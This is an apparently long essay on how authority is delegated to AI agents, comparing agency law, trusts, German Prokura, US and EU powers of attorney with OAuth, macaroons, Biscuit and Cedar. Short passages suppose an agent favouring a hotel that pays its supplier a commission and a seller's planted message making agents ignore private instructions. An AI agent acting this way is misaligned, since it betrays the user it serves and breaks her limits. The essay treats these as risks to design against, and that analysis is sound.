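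Desai and Riedl explain why outsiders need some protection of this kind. If principals could keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody would risk dealing with an agent, and principals would lose the benefit of having one.

It therefore matters where a principal puts a limit. Suppose the traveller privately tells her agent to spend no more than 300 euros, but signs a grant with a limit of 400. If the agent books a room for 380, she owes the 380, because the hotel had good reason to think she had agreed to it. If the grant had contained the 300-euro limit, the hotel could hardly claim to have believed the limit was higher, and she could probably reject the booking, leaving the hotel with an empty room.

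A human agent may have to pay for the loss. An agent who disobeys instructions can owe the principal compensation, and one who has neither actual nor apparent authority can owe it to the outsider, because anyone who claims to act for somebody implicitly promises to have the authority. Software has no money. The company that supplies it might pay, but Desai and Riedl expect such companies to disclaim perfect performance in their terms of service. The loss will then usually stay with the traveller or the hotel.

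Courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI. In American agency law, only a person or an organisation can be an agent, so a court would have to extend the rules by analogy or treat the software's messages as the traveller's own. Either approach would probably make her responsible for a booking within the limits of a grant she had signed. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger. But the tribunal treated the information as the airline's own careless statement, so the case offers little guidance on a customer's agent that overspends.

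### What changes when the agent is software

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law to predict where AI agents will cause trouble. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and how to find customers. Human agents have to interpret such an instruction reasonably, and sometimes have to go back and ask. They also owe the principal loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to list and forbid every kind of self-dealing. They may normally appoint a helper only if the principal seems to have agreed, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached.

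Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing these duties will work on software. Bonuses and fines have no obvious effect on a program that doesn't value money, and they wouldn't prevent the many failures that come from incompetence. A person who checked every step would lose most of the benefit of delegating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable for them.

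Desai and Riedl share some of these doubts but are more optimistic about the remedy. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineering to solve, rather than applying it directly to software, which can't consent to act for anyone and doesn't fear a lawsuit. Their solutions rely especially on the *application programming interface* (API), a specification of the requests that one program will accept from another. A seller's system can require certain information from an agent before letting it buy anything. They think that software could establish who an agent's principal is and how far the agent's authority extends more reliably than the fear of liability does with human agents.

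This is plausible, but shops' existing interfaces mostly limit what the shop will do, not what the customer has allowed. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user named Marla asks her agent for the best phonograph under 500 dollars. A one-click order, as they describe it, contains a product number, a delivery address, card details and login credentials, so a shop could fill Marla's order without learning of her limit. To enforce it, the shop would need a field for spending limits, and shops and agents would have to agree on whether the limit includes tax and delivery, so the API would need its own shared permission vocabulary. Also, agents that shop through ordinary web pages don't use the API.

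### Who pays for an unusual term?

An invented example shows when an unusual term harms people other than the principal who wants it. Suppose that *n* = 10,000 hotels might receive grants from travellers' agents, that checking for an unusual condition costs each hotel *c* = 2 euros, and that the condition is worth *b* = 15 euros to the traveller.

Suppose first that hotels may refuse, at no cost, any grant that their software doesn't recognise. The traveller's agent finds one hotel that will read her condition for an extra 2 euros. She gains 13 euros, and the other 9,999 hotels spend nothing. If every hotel wanted more than 15 euros to read the condition, she would drop it, which would be the right result. There is little reason to forbid an unusual condition when she pays for it herself.

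Now suppose that a limit binds a hotel even if nobody there has read it, or that unusual limits may appear anywhere in a grant, so that hotels have to search every grant for them. All 10,000 hotels then bear the cost, spending a total of 20,000 euros so that she can gain 15. She still bears only about 2 euros of this, so she goes ahead.

```
hotels can refuse freely:   net gain = b - c       = 15 - 2       =      13
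every hotel must check:     net gain = b - (n x c) = 15 - 20,000  = -19,985
```

The second calculation needs the same correction as the watch example. We should compare the 20,000 euros with the benefit to all the travellers who would use such conditions. At 15 euros each, 1,334 travellers would cover the cost. The result depends just as much on *c*. If software could make the check for a tenth of a cent, all 10,000 hotels together would spend only 10 euros, which a single traveller's benefit would cover.

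Refusing a grant usually costs a little. If the agent sends the grant to fifty hotels, and someone at each spends 2 euros' worth of time reading it, the hotels spend 100 euros in total. Only the hotel that gets the booking can recover its 2 euros from the guest. To keep refusal cheap, a hotel's software has to be able to reject an unusual grant without anyone reading it. Refusal is also harder for some organisations. If a bank turns away an existing customer's agent, the customer may be unable to pay her rent, and she can't simply take her request to another bank, because her money is in this one.

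Agency law already answers part of this question. A private instruction doesn't bind a hotel that has no reason to know of it, so hotels needn't search for private instructions. But people who deal with an agent under a written authority generally have to take account of its terms. If courts treat grants the same way, a hotel that files a grant unread may still be bound by its terms, so hotels would have to bear the expense of checking every grant.

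The designers of a grant format can avoid this with a verification rule. All unusual conditions would have to go in one marked field, and a condition placed anywhere else would not bind the hotel. If the hotel's software can't process a condition in that field, the hotel would have to refuse the grant or ask about it. It couldn't ignore the condition and take the booking, because that would turn a narrow permission into a broad one. Under this rule, hotels could reject unusual grants with little effort, and the traveller could still rely on her condition wherever a hotel accepted it.

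The rule has much the same effect as the decision about the ironworks in *Keppell v. Bailey*, where an unusual promise bound the people who had made it but not a later owner. Under the rule, an unusual limit would bind the traveller's agent and any hotel that agreed to it, but no others. The case for banning unusual limits altogether is strongest where outsiders can't refuse, or where even noticing such a limit takes a lot of effort.

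### Terms that the principal didn't write

A closed list might also protect the principal. Under the rule of *privity*, only the parties to a contract have enforceable rights and obligations under it. Kelly (2008), in *Privity of Contract*, notes that people have often criticised the rule for stopping outsiders from enforcing a contract, but that protecting outsiders from its burdens is much less controversial. Bucaria and Gottardo (2022), in *A numerus clausus rationale for the privity of contract*, are more concerned about customers who are parties to a contract but know less about it than the firm does.

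They argue that firms can use non-standard digital contracts to extract more from such customers, and propose a closed list of the proprietary rights that a digital licence may create. Their economic model compares the benefit of reducing firms' market power with the social cost of enforcing standard terms. It shows that some compulsory standardisation can be worthwhile, but not that it always is.

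Bucaria and Gottardo's proposal concerns licences, but customers who sign a grant could face the same problem. A company that supplies shopping agents might ask each new user to sign a grant allowing the agent to "optimise purchases across partner services". A user might learn only later that this lets the agent replace the shop she chose with one that pays the company a commission. Her choice of hotel or shop doesn't protect her, since the seller is happy to accept a broad permission. A company with a million users also has far more reason to study the wording than any one of them does. These users match the many known customers in Merrill and Smith's table, for whom Merrill and Smith expect the law to fix some of the terms.

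Merrill and Smith's own examples suggest that disclosure can sometimes replace fixed terms. American law doesn't let company pension plans waive their managers' duties, but it regulates mutual funds mainly by making them disclose information. Merrill and Smith suggest that mutual funds attract enough investors to support firms such as Morningstar, which study the funds for a fee. If millions of people signed the same few grants, someone might find it worthwhile to review those too.

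The consumer-protection argument gives lawmakers a reason to restrict terms that *widen* an agent's authority, particularly when a company has written them, but no reason to stop a traveller from *narrowing* that authority with a condition about noise. Hotels that find her condition a nuisance can refuse the grant. A permission vocabulary could therefore have a fixed list of terms for adding powers and let people write their own terms for restricting them.

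### How a trust hides its complications

Trust law lets people set unusual conditions without showing them to strangers. In a trust, someone gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for someone else's benefit. Suppose a woman leaves a block of flats to a bank as trustee. The bank must pay the rents to her nephew until he qualifies as a doctor, and after that to her niece, except in any year when the niece earns more than 80,000 euros.

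A tenant, a roofer or a trespasser doesn't need to know any of this. The bank can let, repair or mortgage the flats much as an ordinary owner could. Merrill and Smith describe a trust as ordinary ownership combined with private duties. Outsiders deal with the ownership, while the duties concern the people inside the trust, who can largely write their own terms. Most of the unusual ways of dividing ownership over time in the United States now exist inside trusts, so outsiders are much less likely to run into one. The trust therefore reduces frustration costs without adding much to outsiders' measurement costs.

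The law also protects outsiders who don't know that they are dealing with a trustee:

- If a trustee signs a contract for the trust, the trustee is personally liable for it unless the signature makes clear that only the trust will pay.
- The trustee's personal creditors can take trust property unless the trustee has registered it as belonging to a trust.
- If the trustee injures someone while running the trust, the victim can claim against the trustee as against any other owner. The trust document can decide only whether the trustee gets the money back from the trust.

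In the first two cases, the people inside the trust can shift the risk to outsiders, but only by giving notice in a standard way. Someone hit by a falling roof tile can't read a notice beforehand, so the trust can't reduce the victim's rights.

### Private instructions behind a standard grant

A principal can divide an AI agent's authority in the same way. She gives the agent private instructions in any form she likes, and the agent shows outsiders a grant that uses only listed terms. For the hotel booking, the two parts might look like this:

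The user told the agent to find a room as quiet as the one the user is giving up, to try to stay under EUR 300, and to choose the courtyard side if there is one.

shown to the hotel    MAKE-BOOKING   this hotel, 19-21 March,
                                     total with taxes up to EUR 400
```

The private instructions don't bind the hotel, so it has no reason to look for them, and neither it nor the other 9,999 hotels have anything more to check. The traveller can also change her mind about the courtyard without signing anything new, and she can keep her bargaining position at least partly private. A hotel that sees a limit of 400 euros may be tempted to charge 399, so she has some reason not to reveal the lower figure.

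In exchange, she takes on more risk from her own agent. If the agent ignores a private instruction, the hotel can't tell, and she will probably have to honour the booking. The agent may also favour a hotel that pays its supplier a commission. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that such agents aren't loyal to their users by default. The listed limits cap her losses, but the agent can still make a poor choice within them.

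Whether a condition should be private or part of the grant depends on how often the agent would break it, how much each breach would cost, and how much an outsider would spend checking it. Suppose again that a quiet room is worth 15 euros to the traveller, and that her agent overlooks the noise in one booking out of fifty. Keeping the condition private costs her an average of 30 cents a booking, much less than the 2 euros a hotel would spend reading it, so it should stay private. Now suppose that an agent selling her flat would accept 50,000 euros less than her minimum price once in a thousand sales, an average loss of 50 euros a sale. A buyer's software could check the minimum for almost nothing, so it belongs in the grant, even though the buyer will see it.

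She couldn't rely on these averages if someone were attacking the agent. A dishonest seller who found a message that made agents ignore their private instructions would use it on every agent, and the failure rate could rise from one in fifty to nearly all. Signed limits protect her better against this, if someone other than the seller enforces them. For example, her bank could refuse any payment above 400 euros, whatever the agent had agreed to.

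The comparison with trusts is weakest when something goes wrong. If the bank that manages the flats pays the wrong relative, the right one can sue the bank, which has the money to pay. An AI agent that ignores its instructions can't compensate anyone. The company that supplies the agent could take on something like the trustee's role by promising to cover losses when it disobeys a recorded instruction. Without such a promise, the traveller should set the limit in the grant no higher than she can afford to lose.

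## How has the law fixed the meaning of authority for strangers?

German commercial law makes the same division between private instructions and a standard public grant. Since the nineteenth century, merchants have been able to give an employee a form of authority called *Prokura*. The merchant may give the employee any private instructions, but toward strangers the employee's authority has the same scope for every business in the country. Sections 48 to 53 of the German Commercial Code set out the rules.

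### An authority that the merchant can't narrow

Under section 49, the holder of a Prokura (the *Prokurist*) may carry out every kind of transaction that running a commercial business involves. Because the statute refers to *a* commercial business, not the merchant's own, a brewery's Prokurist could buy a shipment of shoes. The Prokurist needs express permission to sell or mortgage land. Prokura doesn't cover decisions about the business itself, such as winding it up. Koerber and Effer-Uhe (2009), in *Anforderungen an den Nachweis der Vertretungsmacht*, explain that Prokura concerns a firm's dealings with outsiders, not its internal organisation.

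*Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce (IHK), gives the example of a merchant, M, who grants Prokura to P. They agree that P will only buy goods, but P sells some of M's goods instead. The sale binds M, who may have a claim against P but can't undo the deal with the buyer.

Austria has a nearly identical rule. JUSLINE's *§ 50 UGB Unbeschränkbarkeit der Prokura* lists limits that have no effect on outsiders, including limits to certain transactions, circumstances, periods or places. The traveller's grant, for one hotel, up to 400 euros and valid until 10 March, consists almost entirely of such limits, and Prokura can't make any of them binding on outsiders.

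The person who grants an ordinary German power of attorney decides what it covers. Beck (2016), in *Zur Funktionsweise der Prokura als handelsrechtliche Vollmacht*, calls Prokura, a commercial power of attorney, a "typified" authority because the statute settles its scope. An outsider therefore rarely has to ask whether a particular deal falls within it. There is an exception for abuse. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1979), held that outsiders generally needn't investigate private limits on the authority, and that carelessness counts against them at most when they could have recognised that the Prokurist (the holder of Prokura) was knowingly harming the business.

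The merchant can choose from a few standard variations. Under a joint Prokura, the holder can act only together with someone else, which suits an inexperienced employee. The merchant can also limit a Prokura to one branch, but this affects outsiders only if the branches trade under different names.

This arrangement makes sense only if the merchant trusts the employee. Suppose that a Prokurist makes 2,000 deals a year, and that not having to check for private limits saves 5 euros on each, or 10,000 euros a year. Suppose also that enforceable limits would prevent a loss of 100,000 euros each time the Prokurist exceeded them. Prokura is then worthwhile if the Prokurist does so less than once every ten years. A merchant may well expect that of a long-serving employee, but it is a lot to expect of an AI agent that a planted message can mislead.

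### What the register adds

A Prokura takes effect as soon as the merchant expressly grants it. The merchant must then apply to enter it in the public commercial register, and a notary must certify the application. Under the rule, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 53 HGB*, the merchant must also register a joint Prokura as joint and report when a Prokura ends.

The register matters most when a Prokura ends. In another of IHK's examples, a merchant dismisses her Prokurist but forgets to have the entry deleted. The former Prokurist then makes a contract with someone who doesn't know about the dismissal, and that person can hold the merchant to it. This puts the risk on the merchant, who knows about the dismissal and can easily report it.

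The outsider can choose whether to rely on the outdated entry. In a worked case from Universität Potsdam, a seller's former Prokurist makes a contract with a buyer while the register still lists the Prokura. The buyer, but not the seller, may choose either to treat the contract as valid or to insist that the Prokurist no longer had authority.

A similar rule could work for AI agents. A grant would remain valid until its withdrawal was posted at the web address named in the grant, and the principal would bear any loss caused by a delay in posting it. The hotel would only need to check that address to know whether the traveller's grant was still valid.

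### A flexible authority with a different label

German merchants who want to set their own limits can use a *Handlungsvollmacht*, or commercial authority. It can cover a whole business, one kind of transaction or a single deal. Section 54 of the *German Commercial Code*, in Trans-Lex's English text, extends the authority to whatever that kind of business or transaction normally involves. The holder needs specific permission to sell land, borrow money, sign bills of exchange or conduct lawsuits. Any other limit binds outsiders only if they knew or should have known about it.

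The holder's signature shows an outsider which rules apply. A Prokurist normally adds "ppa.", and the holder of a commercial authority adds "i. V.". A supplier who sees "ppa." can look up the Prokura and ignore private limits. A supplier who sees "i. V." can assume the usual scope for that kind of business, but must respect any narrower limit they learn of.

The label "ppa." is useful but not essential. Beck imagines a Prokurist who orders ten tonnes of organic malt on the firm's letterhead but forgets to write "ppa.". The same person orders ten sets of beer-garden furniture, adding "ppa." but leaving out the firm's name. Both orders bind the firm, because both suppliers can tell that the Prokurist is acting for someone else. Software would probably need to be stricter, since a program that checks one field for "ppa." won't accept a letterhead instead.

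German law also automatically gives shop staff a standard authority to make the sales and take the deliveries that are usual in such a shop. Customers therefore don't need to ask whether the person at the till has permission to sell. This authority does not cover buying goods for the shop.

Much the same form of authority can mean different things in different countries. Under article 459 in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), the Swiss counterpart of a Prokurist may do what falls within *the owner's* business. A shoe seller could therefore rely on a German brewery's Prokurist more safely than on a Swiss brewery's.

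### The American form with thirteen subjects

People in the United States often need someone else to manage their money, for instance when they become ill. In 2006, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. More than half the states have adopted it, some with changes. The act includes a form that lists thirteen subjects, such as real property, banks, insurance, taxes and retirement plans. The principal initials the subjects the agent may handle.

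The Act defines each subject at length. If the principal initials "banks and other financial institutions", the agent may open and close accounts, withdraw money, receive statements and borrow, among other things. The principal doesn't have to write out these powers, and the bank's lawyers need to study the definition only once.

Some powers are too dangerous to include in a general subject, so the principal has to grant them separately, next to a printed warning. They include making gifts, changing who will inherit an account, and passing the agent's authority to someone else. An AI permission form could treat unusual or irreversible actions the same way.

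The form has no box for a spending limit, but it has blank lines for special instructions, where a principal could write "no withdrawal above 2,000 dollars without my sister's agreement". This gives the principal far more freedom than Prokura would, but someone at the bank may have to read the instructions. The Act protects a bank that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith, without actually knowing that it has ended or that the agent is exceeding it. A bank that has read the limit can hardly claim not to know about it.

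Lawyers had complained that banks turned away valid documents or insisted on their own forms. The Act therefore gives a bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for more evidence, such as the agent's sworn statement that the document is still in force. The bank then has five business days after receiving the evidence to accept the document. If it refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept and to pay the other side's legal costs. A bank may still refuse if, for example, it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority.

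It is hard to tell how much this duty has reduced refusals, because a refusal usually leaves no public record unless somebody sues. A grant format for AI agents could make refusals easier to study by having relying parties return a standard reason whenever they turn down a grant.

### A European template

Companies have a similar problem when they act abroad. For example, a Spanish company that wants a German lawyer to register a branch in Germany has to prove that it exists, who represents it and who authorised the lawyer (Alfaro Águila-Real, *The European Digital Power of Attorney*). This can require translations, notarial checks and an apostille, an official certificate that a document is genuine.

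*Directive (EU) 2025/25 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2025)* introduces a digital EU power of attorney. A court, notary or other authority must first check the identity of the person granting it and their right to represent the company. Authorities in other EU countries must then accept the document as evidence of the authority it grants, without an apostille. This check replaces much of the work each recipient would otherwise do.

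The template must have fields for the person authorised, the type of representation and the scope. The European Commission had until 31 July 2026 to adopt it and a taxonomy, and member states must apply the new rules from 31 July 2028. The European Parliament and Council let each state decide whether companies must file these documents in a register.

The template's value depends heavily on what people may put in the scope field. If they choose from a list of procedures, such as "register a branch", each entry can have an official translation in advance. If they can write freely, the German registrar may receive a Spanish sentence that is well authenticated but still needs interpreting.

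Alfaro Águila-Real doubts that the form will be worth what it costs to create. It covers steps such as forming subsidiaries, registering branches and merging companies, rather than everyday sales and leases. A small company would normally never use it, and one that occasionally expands abroad might use it once or twice in several decades. Large groups would use it more, but they already have lawyers and routines for this work. Even with the form, someone must check that the document covers the transaction and that nobody has revoked it.

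The Commission estimated that the proposal behind the directive would save companies 437 million euros a year. Alfaro Águila-Real objects that this figure doesn't show how often companies will use the power of attorney, or what governments will spend on it. Estimates of use are also rough guesses, but the objection is good. A standard form has large fixed costs, so a list for AI agents should probably begin with things people do every day.

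A common system would meet a practical need. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2025) found that digital powers of attorney were at different stages of development across the Nordic and Baltic countries and generally didn't work across borders.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet, in which companies could store official credentials and share them with authorities and other businesses. A company could authorise several people to act through its wallet and later withdraw their access. This would help an outsider check who issued a mandate and whether it was still valid. The outsider would still need an agreed vocabulary to know what the mandate allowed.

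### Company roles and authority records

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations. Its *verifiable Legal Entity Identifier*, or vLEI, adds signed digital credentials for the organisation and the people who represent it. Some credentials name an official role from a standard list, such as chief executive or director, and others name a role the organisation defines, such as "buyer for the northern warehouses".

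Both kinds of credential prove that someone holds a role, but not what the role allows them to do. An outsider can often look up a director's powers in the company law of the director's country. But the company decides the powers of a custom role, such as buyer for the northern warehouses, so the outsider has to ask. The vLEI uses separate types of credential for official and custom roles, so a custom role can't pass unnoticed as an official one.

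Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol that their company, ChainIT, designed mainly for payments. Each organisation keeps one record of who may act for it, for what purpose and within what limits. The same record governs a finance director who releases a bank transfer and an AI agent that pays invoices. A person with authority under the record can grant an agent a narrower authority, which might look like this invented example:

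```
granted by     finance director, under authority record version 12
agent          payment agent 4
purpose        pay approved invoices
payees         suppliers on the approved list
limits         EUR 5,000 per payment, EUR 40,000 in total
valid          1 October to 31 December
ask a person   new payee, changed bank account, higher amount
may delegate   no
```

Before a payment, the system checks the grant against the organisation's current record. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payee, the amount or another important detail. It then reserves the money against the agent's total limit and issues a credential that works only once, for that payment.

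Reserving money for each request prevents overspending that a signed limit can't prevent by itself. Suppose the agent has 5,000 euros left and sends two requests for 3,000 euros at the same moment. Each request is within the limit, but together they exceed it. Once the system reserves 3,000 euros for one request, only 2,000 are left for the other.

The agent can make routine payments without a human. If the payee is new or the bank account has changed, someone with independent authority must approve the exact payment after a biometric check. That approval doesn't expand the agent's authority for future payments.

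Blackburn and colleagues let each organisation write its own policies and decide which outcomes they lead to, such as "allow", "hold" or "reject". A bank that receives "allow" doesn't have to interpret the organisation's rules, even if they are unusual. But the bank has to trust that the organisation set up its policies correctly and that ChainIT's system applied them. A private protocol also can't change the law on who bears a loss, so the bank would need a contract or a statute for the protection that the buyer of M's goods had under Prokura.

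### Can software hold any of these authorities?

None of these laws lets software hold authority in its own right. Nearly all German courts and scholars agree that only a human can be a Prokurist, although this isn't explicit in the statute. The usual reason, which Beck examines, is that a Prokura isn't transferable. If a company could hold one, it could replace its director, and someone the merchant never chose would then exercise the power. An earlier German code allowed transfers with the merchant's consent, but the present code doesn't.

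A similar worry applies to software. A supplier can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight while keeping the agent's name and account. A merchant who had tested the old model might not know how the new one would behave.

Like American agency law in general, the American Act allows only a human or an organisation to be an agent, and the EU template authorises "a person". A company that supplies AI agents could, in principle, hold an American power of attorney and use software to do the work. The principal could then sue the company if the software went wrong, which may be why a supplier would hesitate to accept the role.

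Newer technical proposals are similar. Blackburn and colleagues register AI agents as delegates, but treat the agents' authority as coming entirely from a person or organisation. In their draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu also write that automated systems can exercise only the authority a principal has granted.

An outsider has to check both the human's authority and the AI agent's connection to that human. Suppose a brewery's Prokurist uses an AI agent to order malt. The commercial register shows what the Prokurist may do, but not whether the agent works for the Prokurist, so the supplier needs a signed grant as proof. If the Prokurist has limited the agent to 5,000 euros, the rule against narrowing a Prokura probably doesn't help the supplier, because the limit is on the agent's authority, not on the Prokura.

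### Why do strangers accept these forms?

The forms differ in how much the law fixes, and in whether an outsider has to accept them.

| Form | What fixes its scope | Do undisclosed limits bind an outsider? | Must the outsider accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokura | Statute | No, except in cases of obvious abuse | No |
| German commercial authority | Statutory default, which the merchant can narrow | Only if the outsider should have known | No |
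| American statutory form | Statutory definitions, plus any special instructions | Not if the outsider accepts in good faith | Usually, with listed exceptions |
| Digital EU power of attorney | The company, using a common template | National law decides | Yes, as evidence of authority |
| vLEI official role | Company law and the company's own rules | Company law decides | No |
| Provable Authority | The organisation's own record | Contract or general law decides | Only if a contract requires it |

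A fixed definition of authority saves strangers little work if private exceptions can override it. Prokura is easy to check because the statute both defines the authority and protects people who rely on that definition.

A public register works best for authority that lasts. A merchant may employ the same Prokurist for twenty years, so one notarised entry can serve thousands of deals. The traveller's grant, however, lasts a few days and covers one hotel booking. Registering it with a notary could cost more than the room, and a signature that expires soon gives the hotel much of the same assurance.

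German traders don't need a duty to accept Prokura, since they want the sale and the law has removed most of the risk. A bank earns little from letting an elderly customer's son pay her bills under a power of attorney, and it may face a dispute if he turns out to be stealing from her. Legal protection may not be enough to persuade the bank, and she can't simply go to another one, so a duty to accept makes more sense for the bank than for a hotel.

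Such a duty is easier to justify when the terms are standard. The Uniform Law Commission offered states two versions of its rule, one covering any notarised power of attorney and one covering only statutory forms. Lawmakers could make a similar distinction for AI agents. They could reasonably require a bank to honour a listed payment limit that its software can apply almost instantly. It would be much harder to justify requiring a hotel to accept a booking on condition that the new room is as quiet as the old one.

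## How do custom delegation schemes work, and what does checking them involve?

Prokura and the American statutory form fix what an authority means before anyone grants it. In computing, engineers have agreed in detail on how programs should carry and sign permissions, but have mostly left each service or issuer to decide what a permission means. The main designs differ in who writes the terms and who has to understand them.

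We can compare the designs using one part of the traveller's grant, which lets her agent book a room at this hotel for 19-21 March for up to 400 euros, including taxes. The agent then passes the job to a sub-agent that specialises in hotels and gives it a limit of 300 euros.

### OAuth: each service names its own permissions

OAuth lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The agent sends the traveller to a page on the hotel's site, where she logs in and sees what the agent wants to do. If she agrees, the hotel's *authorisation server* gives the agent a token containing "scopes", which are short strings such as `bookings.create`. When the agent makes the booking, the hotel's software checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, belongs to this guest, and contains the required scope.

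The hotel wrote the permission strings itself, so it doesn't have to interpret them, but the agent's developer has to learn that one hotel's `bookings.create` is another's `reservation:write`. The agent usually also has to register with each hotel's server beforehand, which is tedious if it wants to approach two hundred hotels. The strings are also coarse, so the token can't include the 400-euro limit unless the hotel has created a string for it.

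To involve the sub-agent, the agent can use a procedure defined by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. It sends the server a token that identifies the traveller and, if it wishes, another that identifies the sub-agent. It can also name the permissions it wants and the service where the sub-agent will use them. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which might contain:

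```
subject      guest on booking 88213
actor        sub-agent 3K9
               earlier actor: agent 7F3
for use at   this hotel
scope        bookings.create
expires      in 60 seconds
```

Without the "actor" line, the hotel couldn't tell the sub-agent from the traveller. Jones and colleagues call that impersonation rather than delegation. They also require the hotel to base its decision only on the main entries and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as background information. The hotel therefore doesn't check whether agent 7F3 had the authority it passed on, but trusts the server to have checked.

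That is reasonable if the hotel runs the server. If the traveller's identity provider runs it, the provider has to know what `bookings.create` means at this hotel, because Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of such strings to each service. The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the two tokens, so withdrawing the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second.

Engineers are still working on the delegation chain. Token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the actors across different kinds of token. Both drafts help a hotel find out who took part, but checking whether each participant passed on less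 authority than it received is a separate problem.

### Rich Authorization Requests: each service defines its own form

OAuth's strings can't easily express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, therefore let a program send a structured object, which works like a form with named fields. For the hotel it might read:

```
type         https://hotel.example/room-booking
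actions      create
dates        19-21 March
max_total    EUR 400, taxes included
```

The type determines which other fields may appear and what they mean. Anyone who runs a service can define a type. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend naming each type with a web address the designer controls, so that two designers don't accidentally choose the same name. They also supply five common fields, for locations, actions, kinds of data, a particular resource and levels of privilege. But each service decides which values these fields can take, so "cancel" may include accepting a fee at one hotel but not at another.

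Even the common fields can grant more than intended, because an object grants every combination of the values in it. If the agent lists the actions "change" and "cancel" with the traveller's old and new bookings, it gets four permissions, including permission to cancel the new booking. To request only one action for each booking, it has to send two objects.

When a sub-agent asks for less access than the agent had, the server has to compare the two requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare arbitrary requests, because each service defines its own fields. In one of their examples, a banking app has permission to list accounts and read balances and transactions, and then asks only to list accounts. The server can confirm that the type matches, that the approved actions include listing, and that the request names no new location. In another service, "write"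 might include "read", so a request to read would be narrower than an existing permission to write, but the server couldn't tell this from the words alone. A programmer has to code such rules for each type.

Some of the remaining work is finding the definitions. Developers now rely on private agreements for this, but *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes letting programs discover the definitions automatically. Brossard has proposed a stricter common layout with separate places for the subject and the resource. Either proposal could help the agent's program find `max_total`, but the program would still need code to handle it.

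### Macaroons: any holder can add a condition

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2017), in *Macaroons*, a paper first presented in 2014, describe a token that a holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that a program computes from a text and a secret key. The hotel computes the first code from its own secret, and each later code uses the previous one as its key:

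```
code 0 = MAC(hotel's secret, "grant 5521")
code 1 = MAC(code 0, "action = create booking")
code 2 = MAC(code 1, "total with taxes <= EUR 400")
code 3 = MAC(code 2, "total with taxes <= EUR 300")
```

The hotel gives the agent the first three lines of text and code 2. The agent adds the last condition, the 300-euro limit, and computes code 3. It then passes the sub-agent all four lines of text and code 3, but not code 2. The sub-agent can't remove the limit, because it would need code 2 and can't calculate it from code 3. It could add another limit in the same way.

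When the sub-agent tries to book, the hotel recomputes the chain from its secret and checks that the result matches code 3. It then checks the request against every condition. A room at 280 euros passes, but the hotel refuses one at 350 because that price is within the traveller's limit but over the agent's.

All this takes very little computing. In Python tests by Birgisson and colleagues, adding a condition took about 55 millionths of a second and verifying a macaroon took about 96, so a hotel could check about 10,000 macaroons a second. Any difficulty in checking a custom condition comes from finding out what it means.

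Only the hotel can check the macaroon, because checking requires the hotel's secret, and anyone with that secret could also forge grants. The traveller's bank couldn't verify the same token, which is a drawback when strangers deal with each other. Versions that use public keys avoid this problem but run more slowly.

Birgisson and colleagues' most original idea is a condition that a third party has to confirm. In their example, the owner of a private photo emails a link that works only for members of a group, and a separate service keeps the membership list. The site that stores the photo never receives the list and checks only that the link comes with a fresh proof from the membership service.

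The traveller could use this for her quiet room. Her agent would add a condition that a noise-rating service has to approve the booking. The service would compare the rooms and, if satisfied, return a proof valid only for room 214, and the hotel would check the proof and the room number. The service, rather than the hotel, would have to decide what "as quiet as the one I am giving up" means, and it would need noise measurements and probably a fee. This replaces an unfamiliar condition with a familiar one, "this named party has approved", and shifts the work and expense of judging the unfamiliar one to the people who want it.

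Birgisson and colleagues let each service define what its conditions mean, and consider this a strength, but they also say that systems need a common library of well-known conditions, such as expiry times. Madden (2024) shows that when expiry conditions have a shared meaning, software can use the earliest of several in a macaroon. Madden lists "No standard" first among the reasons not to use macaroons.

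### Biscuit and Cedar: conditions in a logical language

Biscuit is a newer token format that combines macaroon-style narrowing with public keys, so any hotel that knows the issuer's public key can check a token. Its conditions use a form of Datalog, a small logical language made of facts and if-then rules. The traveller's identity provider could issue the token, and the parties would each contribute a part:

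```
issuer writes     right("this hotel", "create booking");
                  check if total($t), $t <= 400;

agent adds        check if total($t), $t <= 300;

hotel supplies    resource("this hotel");
                  operation("create booking");
                  total(280);
                  allow if resource($r), operation($o), right($r, $o);
```

The hotel's software looks for variable values that make each line true. It replaces `$t` with 280, finds that both checks pass, and then finds a right that matches the hotel and the operation. By default, facts that the sub-agent adds don't count toward the issuer's checks, so the sub-agent can't write `total(1)` and book an expensive room.

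Biscuit standardises the grammar, but issuers and hotels still have to agree on names such as `total`. If this hotel supplies `price(280)` instead, both checks fail because there is no `total`, and the booking fails even though everyone involved would have accepted it.

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released in 2023, usually sits on the service's side. The hotel might store this policy:

```
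permit (principal == Agent::"3K9",
        action == Action::"createBooking",
        resource == Hotel::"this-hotel")
when { context.total <= 300 };
```

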